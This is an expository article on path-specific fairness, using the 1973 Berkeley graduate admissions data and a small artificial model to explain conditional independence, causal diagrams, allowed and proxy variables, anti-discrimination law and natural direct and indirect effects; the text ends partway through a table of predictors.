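# Path-specific fairness and conditional independence: letting a protected attribute influence a decision only through allowed channels

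## Background: the Berkeley admissions case, causal diagrams and conditional independence

Path-specific fairness allows a protected attribute, such as sex or race, to affect a decision about a person only through certain causal paths. An employer may have to ignore an applicant's sex, for instance, but still be free to weigh a qualification that more men than women hold. Researchers in statistics and machine learning write the requirement either as a limit on the paths in a causal diagram or as a conditional independence, which is a statement about frequencies that an analyst can check in data. The two versions often agree, but not always. The standard example for both is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973.

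### The Berkeley admissions of 1973

In 1972 Congress passed Title IX, which outlawed sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. At first it was unclear whether universities complied, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Homework 5* (2021). *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications to Berkeley's 101 graduate departments. The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%). If men and women had had equal chances across the campus, about 277 more women would have been admitted, a shortfall that chance alone would almost never produce.

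But individual departments made the decisions, so Bickel and his co-authors looked for the departments responsible. They set aside 16 that had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Of the remaining 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined deficit of 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined deficit of 64 men. These deficits could not account for the overall deficit of 277 women.

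The campus-wide gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that were harder to enter. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering. When Bickel and colleagues recalculated the expected number of women admitted department by department, they found that Berkeley had admitted 60 more women than expected, a deviation that chance would produce about three times in a thousand. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and that the gap came from earlier schooling and socialisation, which steered women towards crowded fields. Whether sex should be allowed to influence admission through department choice is a separate, moral question.

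The conclusion also depends on the assumption, stated openly in the article, that men and women who applied to the same field were equally qualified. The 1975 analysis did not use grades or test scores to check this.

Most later work uses a smaller dataset. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* describes it as covering 4,526 applicants to the six largest departments, which admitted 44.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. *UCB_applicants*, the documentation of a derived dataset, notes that the 1975 article does not print these counts, so their origin is unclear. Papers that give 34.6% for women instead of 30.4% are using the larger dataset. The figures below come from the University of Toronto's *Results*, a statistical printout of the smaller one.

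| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62.1% | 108 | 82.4% |
| B | 560 | 63.0% | 25 | 68.0% |
| C | 325 | 36.9% | 593 | 34.1% |
| D | 417 | 33.1% | 375 | 34.9% |
| E | 191 | 27.7% | 393 | 23.9% |
| F | 373 | 5.9% | 341 | 7.0% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Departments A and B admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants. More than half of the men applied to these departments, but only 7% of the women did. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an extract from a statistics textbook, adjusts for this difference by giving each department the same weight for both sexes. The average admission rates are then 39% for men and 43% for women.

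### Conditional independence and three parity criteria

Write A for the protected attribute (here sex), M for the department and D for the decision. Conditional independence, written D ⟂ A | M, means that among people with the same M, the distribution of decisions does not depend on A. For a yes-or-no decision this is an equality of rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a, M = m) = P(D = 1 | A = a′, M = m), for every department m and every pair of groups a and a′.

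Conditional independence would require the two percentages in each row of the table to match. They do in departments B to F, apart from differences that chance easily explains, but not in department A, where the gap favours women. A test across all six departments therefore rejects conditional independence (p = 0.003).

Bickel and colleagues invented an example in which each department admits men and women at exactly the same rate. A department of "machismatics" receives applications from 400 men and 200 women and admits half of each. A department of "social warfare" receives applications from 150 men and 450 women and admits a third of each. Yet the university as a whole admits 45% of the men and 38% of the women.

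A second version of the story shows the opposite problem. Machismatics now admits 250 men and 50 women, while social warfare admits 200 women and no men. Machismatics admits 50 too few women and social warfare 50 too many, so the differences sum to zero across the campus even though both departments treat the sexes very differently. A test of conditional independence can detect this because the condition must hold in each department separately.

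Two other criteria have the same form. One requires an outcome Y that the decision-maker is trying to predict, such as later performance. The Berkeley data don't include this variable.

- Demographic parity, D ⟂ A: decisions have the same distribution in every group.
- Conditional parity, D ⟂ A | M: decisions have the same distribution in every group among people with the same M.
- Equalized odds, D ⟂ A | Y: decisions have the same distribution in every group among people with the same actual outcome.

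*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) lists all three as independence statements and calls the second "conditional statistical parity". All three concern only frequencies, not what caused a decision.

### Causal diagrams and interventions

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point in the same direction. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) draws the Berkeley case with three arrows: from sex to department (A → M), from department to decision (M → D), and from sex to decision (A → D). Two directed paths therefore run from sex to the decision, one along the direct arrow and one through department choice. Department is a mediator, meaning a variable that the protected attribute affects and that in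 turn affects the decision.

Behind the arrows stand structural equations, one for each variable:

A = f_A(U_A), M = f_M(A, U_M), D = f_D(A, M, U_D).

Each equation assigns the variable on the left a value based on its direct causes and a noise term U. The noise term covers everything else that affects the variable, such as an applicant's tastes or a committee's mood. If we treat the noise terms as independent, we assume that the diagram omits no confounder, meaning a common cause of two of its variables.

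An intervention replaces one of the equations with a constant. The notation do(M = m) means that every applicant's department becomes m, whatever their sex or tastes, and the arrows into M disappear from the diagram. This differs from observing M = m. Department A admitted 64% of the people who applied to it, but 88% of its applicants were men, whose admission rate there was lower. Suppose all 4,526 applicants had to apply to department A, and it kept its separate rates for men and women. If sex were the only confounder, the overall rate would be 0.595 × 62.1% + 0.405 × 82.4%, or about 70%.

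A potential outcome is the value that a variable would take for one person under an intervention, with that person's noise terms unchanged. An example is whether a particular woman would have been admitted to department C had she been a man. No dataset records the same person's admission outcome both as a woman and as a man. Measuring influence along a single path requires a nested potential outcome, in which A has one value along some paths and another value along the rest.

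### From diagrams to independences

A causal diagram implies some independences even without numbers. The rule for finding them is d-separation, which *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) states using only three kinds of variable. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. Holding a mediator or a confounder on the path fixed blocks it. A common effect, where two arrows on the path meet head to head, blocks the path unless it or one of its effects is held fixed. If a set of variables blocks every path between A and D, then A and D are independent given that set.

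Without the direct arrow A → D, the only path from A to D in the Berkeley diagram runs through M. Holding M fixed blocks that path, so D ⟂ A | M must hold. This is the causal argument for comparing admission rates within departments.

The argument fails if department and decision share an unrecorded cause. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection with Bickel, using the applicant's state of residence as the common cause. In his example, department is a common effect of sex and residence, so comparing applicants within a department opens a path from sex through residence to the decision.

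Suppose, for example, that half of the applicants of each sex are strong in mathematics. All the men apply to engineering, but only the strong women do. Engineering admits 80% of strong applicants and 40% of weak ones, regardless of sex. It therefore admits 60% of men and 80% of women, even though sex has no direct influence on its decisions. If the department then reduces every woman's chance of admission by 20 percentage points, both rates are 60%, and the department passes the test of conditional independence despite openly discriminating against women.

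Even without a hidden common cause, an independence in the data does not prove that an arrow is missing. That inference requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the diagram implies. Faithfulness fails when paths cancel. In an example from Baer and colleagues, one variable raises a first mediator by 3 and a second by 2, and the final variable weights the mediators by −2 and 3. The contributions are −6 and 6, so the first variable has no net effect on the last. They consider exact cancellation unusual unless somebody constructs the variables carefully. Kilbertus and colleagues reply, in effect, that designers of predictors do construct them this way. Their point is more relevant to fairness work, since a designer who wants to remove an influence may choose weights that cancel it.

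Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, give a starker example. A fair coin toss decides each application, but the applicant's sex and department determine whether heads or tails means admission. Every applicant has a one-half chance of admission, so conditional independence holds. Yet changing an applicant's sex while keeping the department and the toss the same would reverse the decision. They conclude that rejecting conditional independence shows the process was unfair, provided there is no confounder, but failing to reject it leaves fairness "undecidable".

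Bhadane and colleagues then allowed for a hidden common cause of department and decision, which left only a weaker test. For each department, the test adds the larger of the two sexes' probabilities of applying there and being admitted to the larger of their probabilities of applying there and being rejected. If sex has no direct influence on the decision, this sum cannot exceed 1. They found no violation in a million simulated draws based on the six-department data, and again called fairness undecidable.

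That result provides very little information about Berkeley's committees, because no pattern of admissions could have failed the test given where people applied. The largest sum in the data is about 0.32, for department C. If that department had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been only 0.44, and no other department's sum could have been higher.

### The running example

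Real admissions data leave too much unknown to show exactly what a restriction on paths does. A small artificial model with known equations avoids the problem:

- A is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 (the group).
- M = 2A + U (a test score).
- Y = A + M + V (later performance).

The noise terms U and V are independent of A and of each other, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The diagram has arrows A → M, M → Y and A → Y, the same shape as Berkeley's, with performance in place of the admission decision. U points only into M, and V only into Y. The decision D is a prediction of Y, with an arrow from each input the designer uses and no outgoing arrows.

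Substituting the second equation into the third gives Y = 3A + U + V, so average performance is 0 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. One point of this gap is direct, because switching A from 0 to 1 with M held fixed raises Y by 1. The other two points pass through M, because the switch raises the score by 2 and each point of score adds one point of performance. No arrows point into A, so these differences between groups are also effects of intervening on A.

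Group membership A confounds the effect of the score M on Y because it raises both. A straight line fitted to predict Y from M without accounting for A has a slope of 1.25, but an intervention that raises M by one point raises Y by exactly 1. The extra 0.25 arises because people with high scores more often belong to group 1.

The three parity criteria also give different results in this example. Suppose first that the decision is the score, D = M. Conditional parity holds because people with the same score receive the same decision. Demographic parity fails because the groups' average decisions differ by 2. Equalized odds also fails. If the noise is normally distributed, then among people with equal later performance, those in group 1 receive decisions 0.5 higher on average.

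Suppose instead that D = M − 2A. This equals U, so the decision is independent of the group and demographic parity holds. Conditional parity fails, because two people with the same score but different groups receive decisions 2 points apart. Both arrows into D are present, but A's direct influence on D exactly cancels its influence through M.

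## Deciding which channels are allowed

Conditional parity compares people with the same M, which makes sense only if M is an acceptable basis for the decision. The data can't show whether it is, because the same equations in the running example could describe a fair test of skill or a test whose questions favour group 1. Somebody has to label each channel as allowed or forbidden before anyone can measure or remove the forbidden influence.

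Judging each path separately would be most precise, but Kilbertus and colleagues call it tedious in practice. A diagram with ten mediators, each affecting all the later ones, has 1,024 directed paths from A to D. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore label a few variables and apply a default rule to every other path.

### Two defaults

The sceptical default forbids every path from A to the decision unless a resolving variable blocks it. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory, such as department choice at Berkeley. Other papers call it an allowed variable. A variable blocks a directed path if it lies on the path between the two ends. The definition is then:

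- **Unresolved discrimination.** A variable V exhibits unresolved discrimination if there is a directed path from A to V that no resolving variable blocks, and V is not itself resolving.

If the analyst labels no variable as resolving, the rule forbids every directed path from A to the decision, which is a causal counterpart of demographic parity. If the actual outcome Y is the only resolving variable, the rule is a causal counterpart of equalized odds. The correspondence is inexact because A and the decision can be statistically dependent even when no directed path connects them.

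The benevolent default permits every path unless it passes through a proxy. Formally, a proxy is any variable downstream of A that the analyst chooses to label as one. In practice Kilbertus and colleagues have in mind something observable that correlates strongly with A and should not affect the prediction, such as a first name or the language spoken at home. They give two definitions, with Z here standing for the proxy:

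- **Potential proxy discrimination.** A variable V exhibits potential proxy discrimination if there is a directed path from A to V that a proxy blocks, and V is not itself a proxy.
- **Proxy discrimination.** A predictor D exhibits no proxy discrimination based on Z if P(D | do(Z = z)) = P(D | do(Z = z′)) for all values z and z′.

The first definition concerns only the arrows in the causal graph, while the second concerns the net effect of setting everyone's proxy to a given value. They differ because a designer who gives the predictor access to Z can choose weights that cancel Z's influence on the other inputs.

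The intervention is on the proxy because intervening on race or sex is hard even to describe, and no experimenter can assign either at random. A proxy such as the name on an application is easy to change. If the proxy affects none of the other inputs, the designer can avoid proxy discrimination by leaving it out.

The two defaults give different answers in an example with three mediators between race (A) and an employer's decision on job applications (D). Exam grades (M) are labelled as allowed, neighbourhood (Z) is labelled as a proxy, and gaps in employment (X) have no label. Race affects all three, and neighbourhood also affects grades through the local schools.

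| Path | Sceptical default | Benevolent default |
|---|---|---|
| A → M → D | permitted | permitted |
| A → Z → D | forbidden | forbidden |
| A → X → D | forbidden | permitted |
| A → D | forbidden | permitted |
| A → Z → M → D | permitted | forbidden |

An employer who looks only at employment gaps passes the benevolent rule but fails the sceptical one. An employer who looks only at grades passes the sceptical rule but fails the benevolent one, because race affects grades partly through neighbourhood, which is a proxy. So the sceptical rule isn't always stricter, since it accepts any influence that arrives through an allowed variable, even if that influence passed through a proxy first.

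The benevolent default also permits the direct arrow from race to the decision, which few people would want. An analyst can rule out that arrow by treating the race recorded on a form as a proxy for race itself. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that the recorded attribute is often an imperfect measurement anyway.

In the running example, the predictor D = 0.5 + M has no unresolved discrimination if the score M is an allowed variable. If M is a proxy, the predictor exhibits proxy discrimination even though the equations are the same, because setting everyone's score to m makes every prediction 0.5 + m, which depends on m.

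### What counts as a proxy

Both defaults consider only variables downstream of A, so they miss some proxies. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example in which religion is the protected attribute. The religion of an applicant's parents is an excellent proxy for the applicant's religion, but it is a cause of the applicant's religion, not an effect. No directed path runs from the applicant's religion to a decision based only on the parents' religion, so both defaults allow such a decision.

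They also describe a bank that uses social media to find out which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but the bank's model treats holidays as an input, so changing the entry for religion leaves the holidays unchanged.

Their remedy is a statistical check on the inputs. Once the allowed inputs M are known, the disallowed inputs X should add almost no information about A:

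|P(A = a | M = m) − P(A = a | M = m, X = x)| / sd(A) < ε

Here sd(A) is the standard deviation of A, and the regulator chooses the threshold ε. The check has to cover combinations of inputs. Suppose that equal shares of men and women own pets, but pet ownership is correlated with salary among men and not among women. Then pet ownership alone doesn't help predict an applicant's sex, but pet ownership and salary together predict it better than salary alone.

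Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, uses a different test, based on prediction. In the paper's example, a bank predicts loan defaults from two variables, a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both variables lose all their predictive power, because they had predicted default only by indicating divorce. By this standard, the score M in the running example is partly a proxy, because its slope falls from 1.25 to 1 once the model includes A.

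Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares many definitions of proxy discrimination and concludes that no single one is correct. Some require only that a variable can predict the protected attribute. Others require that the model uses the variable, or that it uses the variable because of this predictive power. Tschantz warns that, with so many measures of association available, an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and call almost any feature a proxy. Calling a feature a proxy therefore requires an argument for why its use is objectionable, as well as a correlation with the protected attribute.

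### Who assigns the labels

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) introduced the explanatory attribute, an early version of the allowed variable. It must correlate with the protected attribute and give objective information about the outcome. An analyst can check both conditions in data, but meeting them doesn't make an attribute acceptable. Working hours may be a good explanation for a pay gap, but whether someone is a husband or a wife might meet both conditions and still be a poor one, because it is nearly the same as the person's sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore assume that the law or a domain expert chooses the attribute.

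They illustrate the effect of the choice with an invented university that has two programmes and 1,000 applicants of each sex. Medicine has 800 female and 200 male applicants, and admits 15% of the women and 25% of the men. Computer science has 200 female and 800 male applicants, and admits 35% of the women and 45% of the men. Overall, the university admits 19% of women and 41% of men, a gap of 22 percentage points.

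To find how much of this gap the choice of programme explains, they estimate the rate at which each programme would have admitted everyone without bias. For each programme, they use the midpoint of its rates for men and women, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates, the university would have admitted 24% of women and 36% of men. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points of the gap, and they call the remaining 10 bad discrimination.

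Choosing the midpoint is itself a judgement. Using each programme's actual overall rate instead, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would raise the explained part to 15.6 points. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this option because it would count some of medicine's bias against women as a high admission standard. Women are most of medicine's applicants, so the bias lowers its overall rate.

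Chockler and Halpern let a regulator decide which inputs are allowed. A bank builds a lending system, discloses its inputs and how it computes them, and asks the regulator to allow some of them. The bank has to show a business need, for instance by arguing that it would stop lending if it had to ignore salary. The system is fair if changing an applicant's protected attributes while keeping the allowed inputs fixed never changes the lending decision. This must hold for each applicant, not only on average.

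Allowing another variable can make a fair system unfair, as an example from Chockler and Halpern shows. In an invented population, every woman has a low salary and low impulsivity, and every man has a high salary and high impulsivity. The bank lends to anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so everybody gets a loan and sex makes no difference. If the regulator allows salary, the test holds a woman's salary at low and changes her sex to male. Her impulsivity becomes high, and the bank refuses the loan. The system is now unfair because salary no longer changes to offset the effect of impulsivity. A regulator therefore has to assess the set of labels as a whole.

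### How the law draws the line

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for jobs where neither had been shown to relate to performance, regardless of the employer's intentions. Under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparate impact.

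Disparate treatment corresponds only loosely to the direct arrow A → D, and business necessity only loosely to the allowed label on a mediator. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the direct effect is at best an incomplete account of Title VII, which also forbids decisions where sex was one motivating factor among several. Deliberately using a proxy is also unlawful. As Fagan notes, the Supreme Court repeated in its 2023 ruling on university admissions that an institution may not do indirectly what it may not do directly.

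Business necessity also depends on the alternatives. In a causal diagram a variable is either allowed or not, but under the lending rules Fagan describes, a practice with a disparate impact must serve a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not meet. Suppose the bank finds that an applicant's history of military service predicts default as well as the two divorce proxies do, and is unrelated to marital status. The bank could no longer defend using the proxies, even if they were perhaps defensible before this discovery. Fagan would generalise this into a rule that a decision-maker should drop a proxy whenever doing so doesn't reduce accuracy.

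Federal enforcement has changed since Fagan wrote. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its lending regulation. Workers can still sue under the disparate-impact provision that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, because an executive order can't repeal a statute.

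Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, report that Colorado and New York require insurers to show that their pricing systems don't discriminate. Neither state names the criteria, but the statistics the states specify correspond to conditional parity given legitimate risk factors and to a test of whether a rating factor acts as a proxy for the protected attribute. An auditor runs the proxy test by checking how much the factor's coefficient changes when the protected attribute is added to the regression.

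Huang and Hooker applied both tests to prices quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. All 34 failed conditional parity, with annual premiums $34 to $158 higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk. The usual proxy test flagged none of the insurers. After they corrected its standard errors, the test found a statistically significant shift for all 34, and for 16 the shift was large enough to count as a violation. Because the data describe zip codes rather than individual customers, the results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about any one insurer.

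European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. Direct discrimination has only narrow exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement. UK law uses much the same categories, and Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) translate them into decision theory in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*. They think developers should start from legal principles rather than the standard fairness criteria.

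### Hard cases

A criminal record reflects both what a person did and how closely the police were watching. Suppose 10% of each group has committed an offence relevant to a job, and courts convict 20% of the offenders in group 0 and 40% of those in group 1. Then 2% of group 0 and 4% of group 1 have a record. An employer who rejects everyone with a record satisfies conditional parity given the record, but rejects twice as large a share of group 1 even though both groups offended at the same rate.

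The sceptical default can express the problem if the analyst treats conduct, rather than the record, as the resolving variable. It then permits the path from race to the record through conduct but forbids the one through policing. But the employer sees only the record, so separating the two paths would require outside evidence on how often offenders in each group escape conviction.

Žliobaitė and colleagues describe a lawsuit against a large consultancy that screened job candidates by criminal record. By their account, the court found the practice discriminatory because a conviction was not relevant at that stage of hiring. However, Chockler and Halpern write that researchers still debate whether letting employers see these records helps or hurts Black applicants.

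Child welfare has the same difficulty. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, discuss a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where people call the child-abuse hotline about non-white families far more often than about white ones. Reported families then face more scrutiny and more requirements, which give them more chances to fail and confirm the prediction.

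Sex affects strength, and some construction work requires strength, so a hiring decision may depend on it, but only to the extent that the job needs it. If workers carry 25-kilogram bags, a test that demands 50 kilograms excludes people who could do the work, and more of them will be women than men. Labeling strength simply as allowed or not allowed misses this limit, because the label doesn't restrict how heavily the decision may rely on strength.

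Courts have been stricter when employers use a proxy for strength. Alabama once required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of women and fewer than 1% of men. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court rejected the rule and observed that the state could test strength directly. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Kalliri* (2017), which concerned a minimum height of 1.70 metres for Greek police recruits. In both cases, hiring physically capable people was a legitimate aim, but body size was a poor measure of that capability.

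**Department choice.** Bickel and colleagues traced the Berkeley gap to schooling and socialisation that steered women towards crowded fields. An admissions committee can't undo this, so it seems reasonable to let the committee treat department as an allowed variable. But if the engineering faculty had told women not to apply, department choice would reflect the university's own discouragement, and treating it as allowed would let the university benefit from what it had done. Department could therefore be an allowed variable in a complaint against the committee but a forbidden one in a complaint against the university, because the label depends on who is answerable for the decision.

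### Convenient labels

A decision-maker has an incentive to get its preferred variables allowed. In the running example, suppose an employer defines a "suitability score" S = A + M and persuades a regulator to allow it. The decision D = S then has no unresolved discrimination, because S blocks both paths from A, and decisions are independent of the group given S. Yet average decisions differ by 3 points between the groups, and one of those points comes directly from group membership, which the employer included in the score.

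In a subtler example from Chockler and Halpern, a bank gets permission to use salary and to convert all salaries into an internal unit. During the conversion, it replaces the last digit with 0 or 1 according to the applicant's sex, so that 87,325 becomes either 87,320 or 87,321. The bank can then base its decisions entirely on sex while using only an allowed variable. The regulator can catch this only by checking how the bank computes each input from the raw data.

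Even an honest request to allow a variable can be self-serving, because in Chockler and Halpern's scheme the bank makes its requests after building the system, when it already knows which variables it would most like to keep. In an example they take from earlier legal research, a state government hiring budget analysts prefers graduates of prestigious universities because such graduates have done best in the past. This preference disadvantages African-American applicants, and Chockler and Halpern would require a strong business case before allowing university rank. They add that if some groups still find the approved system discriminatory, the regulator's choice of allowed variables might be grounds for a legal challenge. If a complaint has merit, the regulator can disallow one variable at a time to find the source of the problem.

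These safeguards help, but they depend on a regulator with access to the data and the skill to use it. Chockler and Halpern concede that a bank with better machine learning than its regulator might find proxies that the regulator misses.

### Whether race or sex can be a separate cause

Everything so far assumes that A is one variable and its effects are others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, who disagree with them, set out the argument in four steps:

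1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if others treat her worse and her race causes this.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular, meaning that an intervention can change race without also changing the other variables or mechanisms directly.
3. Race is socially constructed, so its effects are not modular.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

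The Berkeley equations assume modularity. To isolate the direct effect of sex A, an analyst holds department M fixed and switches A in the equation for D. This assumes that "woman" and "mathematics department" would still mean what they do now to an admissions committee if sex had no connection with what people study.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that they would not, and they use Catholicism to explain why. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, even though a diagram could show being Catholic as their cause. The relation is constitutive, like that between a water molecule and its atoms. One Catholic can skip Mass without changing the category. But if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the category itself would have changed, and we could learn little about its new effects from its old ones.

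They think sex works the same way. They see mathematics' status as a male subject as part of the social meaning of sex, not a separate effect of it. To argue for this, they compare sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people for having attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but would not be discriminating in the sense that worries us about sex, because earlobes don't determine how society treats people. If earlobes came to steer people into different subjects and careers, rejecting someone for them would become discrimination in that sense. So the patterns that a diagram draws as "indirect effects" are what make the "direct effect" objectionable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that separating the two has little moral or metaphysical justification.

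Most replies replace race with something easier to change. Mossé and colleagues attribute to Greiner and Rubin the proposal to study perceived race, since a decision-maker reacts to what they believe about an applicant and an experimenter can change that belief. In a well-known experiment of this kind, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Mossé and colleagues answer that perceived race has the same problem. If names and schools are part of what race is, then perceiving someone's race involves perceiving their name and school.

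Kilbertus and colleagues suggest intervening on proxies, which avoids having to imagine changing a person's race. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger defends a similar approach, which treats a name as a signal of race rather than a component of it. Mossé and colleagues object that this works only if every troublesome variable is a signal, including education and social position. Race would then be little more than appearance and ancestry, a view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

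Mossé and colleagues' own solution is causal abstraction, which uses two models instead of one. They illustrate it with a bird trained to peck at red objects. A detailed model contains shades such as crimson and cyan, and a simpler one contains only red and blue. A mapping called an alignment assigns each shade to a colour. The simple model is a sound abstraction if changing crimson to cyan in the detailed model has the same result as changing red to blue in the simple one. Nobody can change an object's colour without changing its shade, but this is not a problem because the two variables never appear in the same model.

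In this analogy, race corresponds to colour, and names, schooling, appearance and social position correspond to shades. Changing a person's race then means changing enough of these features that the alignment assigns the person to another race. Mossé and colleagues therefore reject the inference that causal models of race fail because race is socially constructed. Modularity has to hold within each model, but not between them.

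They acknowledge that the approach has its own difficulty. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé and changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, may both change the applicant's apparent race but have different effects on callbacks. If such differences are large, there is no single effect of race to measure. Whether a good enough alignment exists is partly an empirical question. Which features to change is also a moral question, as the US Supreme Court's *Bostock* case shows. The majority compared a gay man who had been fired with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

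*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) gives up modularity. It uses backtracking counterfactuals, which leave the causal laws intact and explain a different value of A by different background conditions. The method therefore doesn't require changing a person's race while leaving the rest of the model alone.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is strongest against the idea that analysts can use a diagram to discover what is part of sex and what is an effect of it, and weaker against a test of one specific decision. Whether Berkeley's committees would have decided differently if the sex marked on an application had been changed is a clear question with a definite answer, whatever sex turns out to be. But that answer covers only the mark on the form. An analyst who also draws an arrow from sex to department and labels department as allowed has made two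 separate judgements, that department choice is distinct from sex and that its influence on admission is acceptable.

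## Computing the influence that travels along forbidden paths

Once the channels are labeled as allowed or forbidden, an analyst can compute how much influence travels along the forbidden ones. The difference in decision rates between two groups doesn't show this. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) describe two imaginary universities that each admit men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. At the first, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of their applicants, and the rest apply to arts departments, which admit 10%. At the second, department makes no difference, and the university admits 24% of men and 10% of women. If department is an allowed variable, the first university has no forbidden influence, while the entire gap at the second is forbidden.

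To tell such cases apart, the analyst changes a person's sex along one path, keeps it the same along the others, and compares the resulting decisions.

### Nested counterfactuals

With a single mediator M, this comparison relies on the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a′)). In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) explain it as the outcome Y if A were a, but M had the value it would have if A were a′. The analyst first computes M(a′), then substitutes it into the equation for Y along with a.

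Some nested counterfactuals correspond to things people can really do. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of smoking, which exposes a person to both nicotine and smoke. Suppose smoke affects health by causing lung cancer, and nicotine affects it in other ways. Someone who wears a nicotine patch has a smoker's exposure to nicotine but a non-smoker's exposure to smoke. Sex and race are harder to separate into components like this, but the résumé experiments with randomly assigned names come close to doing so.

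A US federal appeals court made a similar comparison in 1996. It wrote that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". For a woman who applies for a job, Nabi and Shpitser translate this into the decision D(male, M(female)), where the employer treats her as a man but her qualifications are those she has as a woman.

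Let a′ be the baseline value of A and a the switched value, and let E[·] denote an average over the population. The two effects are:

- Natural direct effect = E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]
- Natural indirect effect = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a′))]

Here Y(a) is short for Y(a, M(a)), where A has the same value on every path. The effects are called "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would have had under a or a′, rather than one the analyst picks. Adding the two effects cancels the nested term and leaves the total effect, E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a′)].

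In the running example, M = 2A + U and Y = A + M + V, so

Y(a, M(a′)) = a + 2a′ + U + V.

With group 0 as the baseline, the averages of Y(0), Y(1, M(0)) and Y(1) are 0, 1 and 3. The direct effect is therefore 1 and the indirect effect is 2, which matches the earlier split of the 3-point gap.

The choice of baseline makes no difference here, because the equation for Y adds A and M, but it makes a large difference in the six-department Berkeley data. If department and decision have no hidden common cause, we can calculate the effects from the admission rates. Berkeley admitted 30.4% of the women. If it had admitted them at the men's rate in each department, it would have admitted 30.2%. With women as the baseline, the direct effect of being male is therefore almost zero, and the indirect effect through department choice accounts for the whole 14-point gap.

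Berkeley admitted 44.5% of men, but would have admitted 51.6% if it had applied the women's admission rate in each department. With men as the baseline, the direct effect of being male is therefore about −7 percentage points, and the indirect effect is about +21. These results differ from those for women because of department A, which favoured women and received 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's. A female complainant would want the calculation for women, but anyone who reports "the direct effect" at Berkeley has to say which baseline they used.

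Papers also differ on the sign of the indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim measure it from the switched value back to the baseline, so in their notation the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect.

### Effects on a prediction

The same definitions apply to a decision, with D in place of Y. The table lists five ways to predict later performance in the running example, all with the correct average of 1.5.

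| Predictor | Description | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 = A + M | Best prediction from group and score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| P2 = 0.25 + 1.25M | Line fitted to the score alone | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
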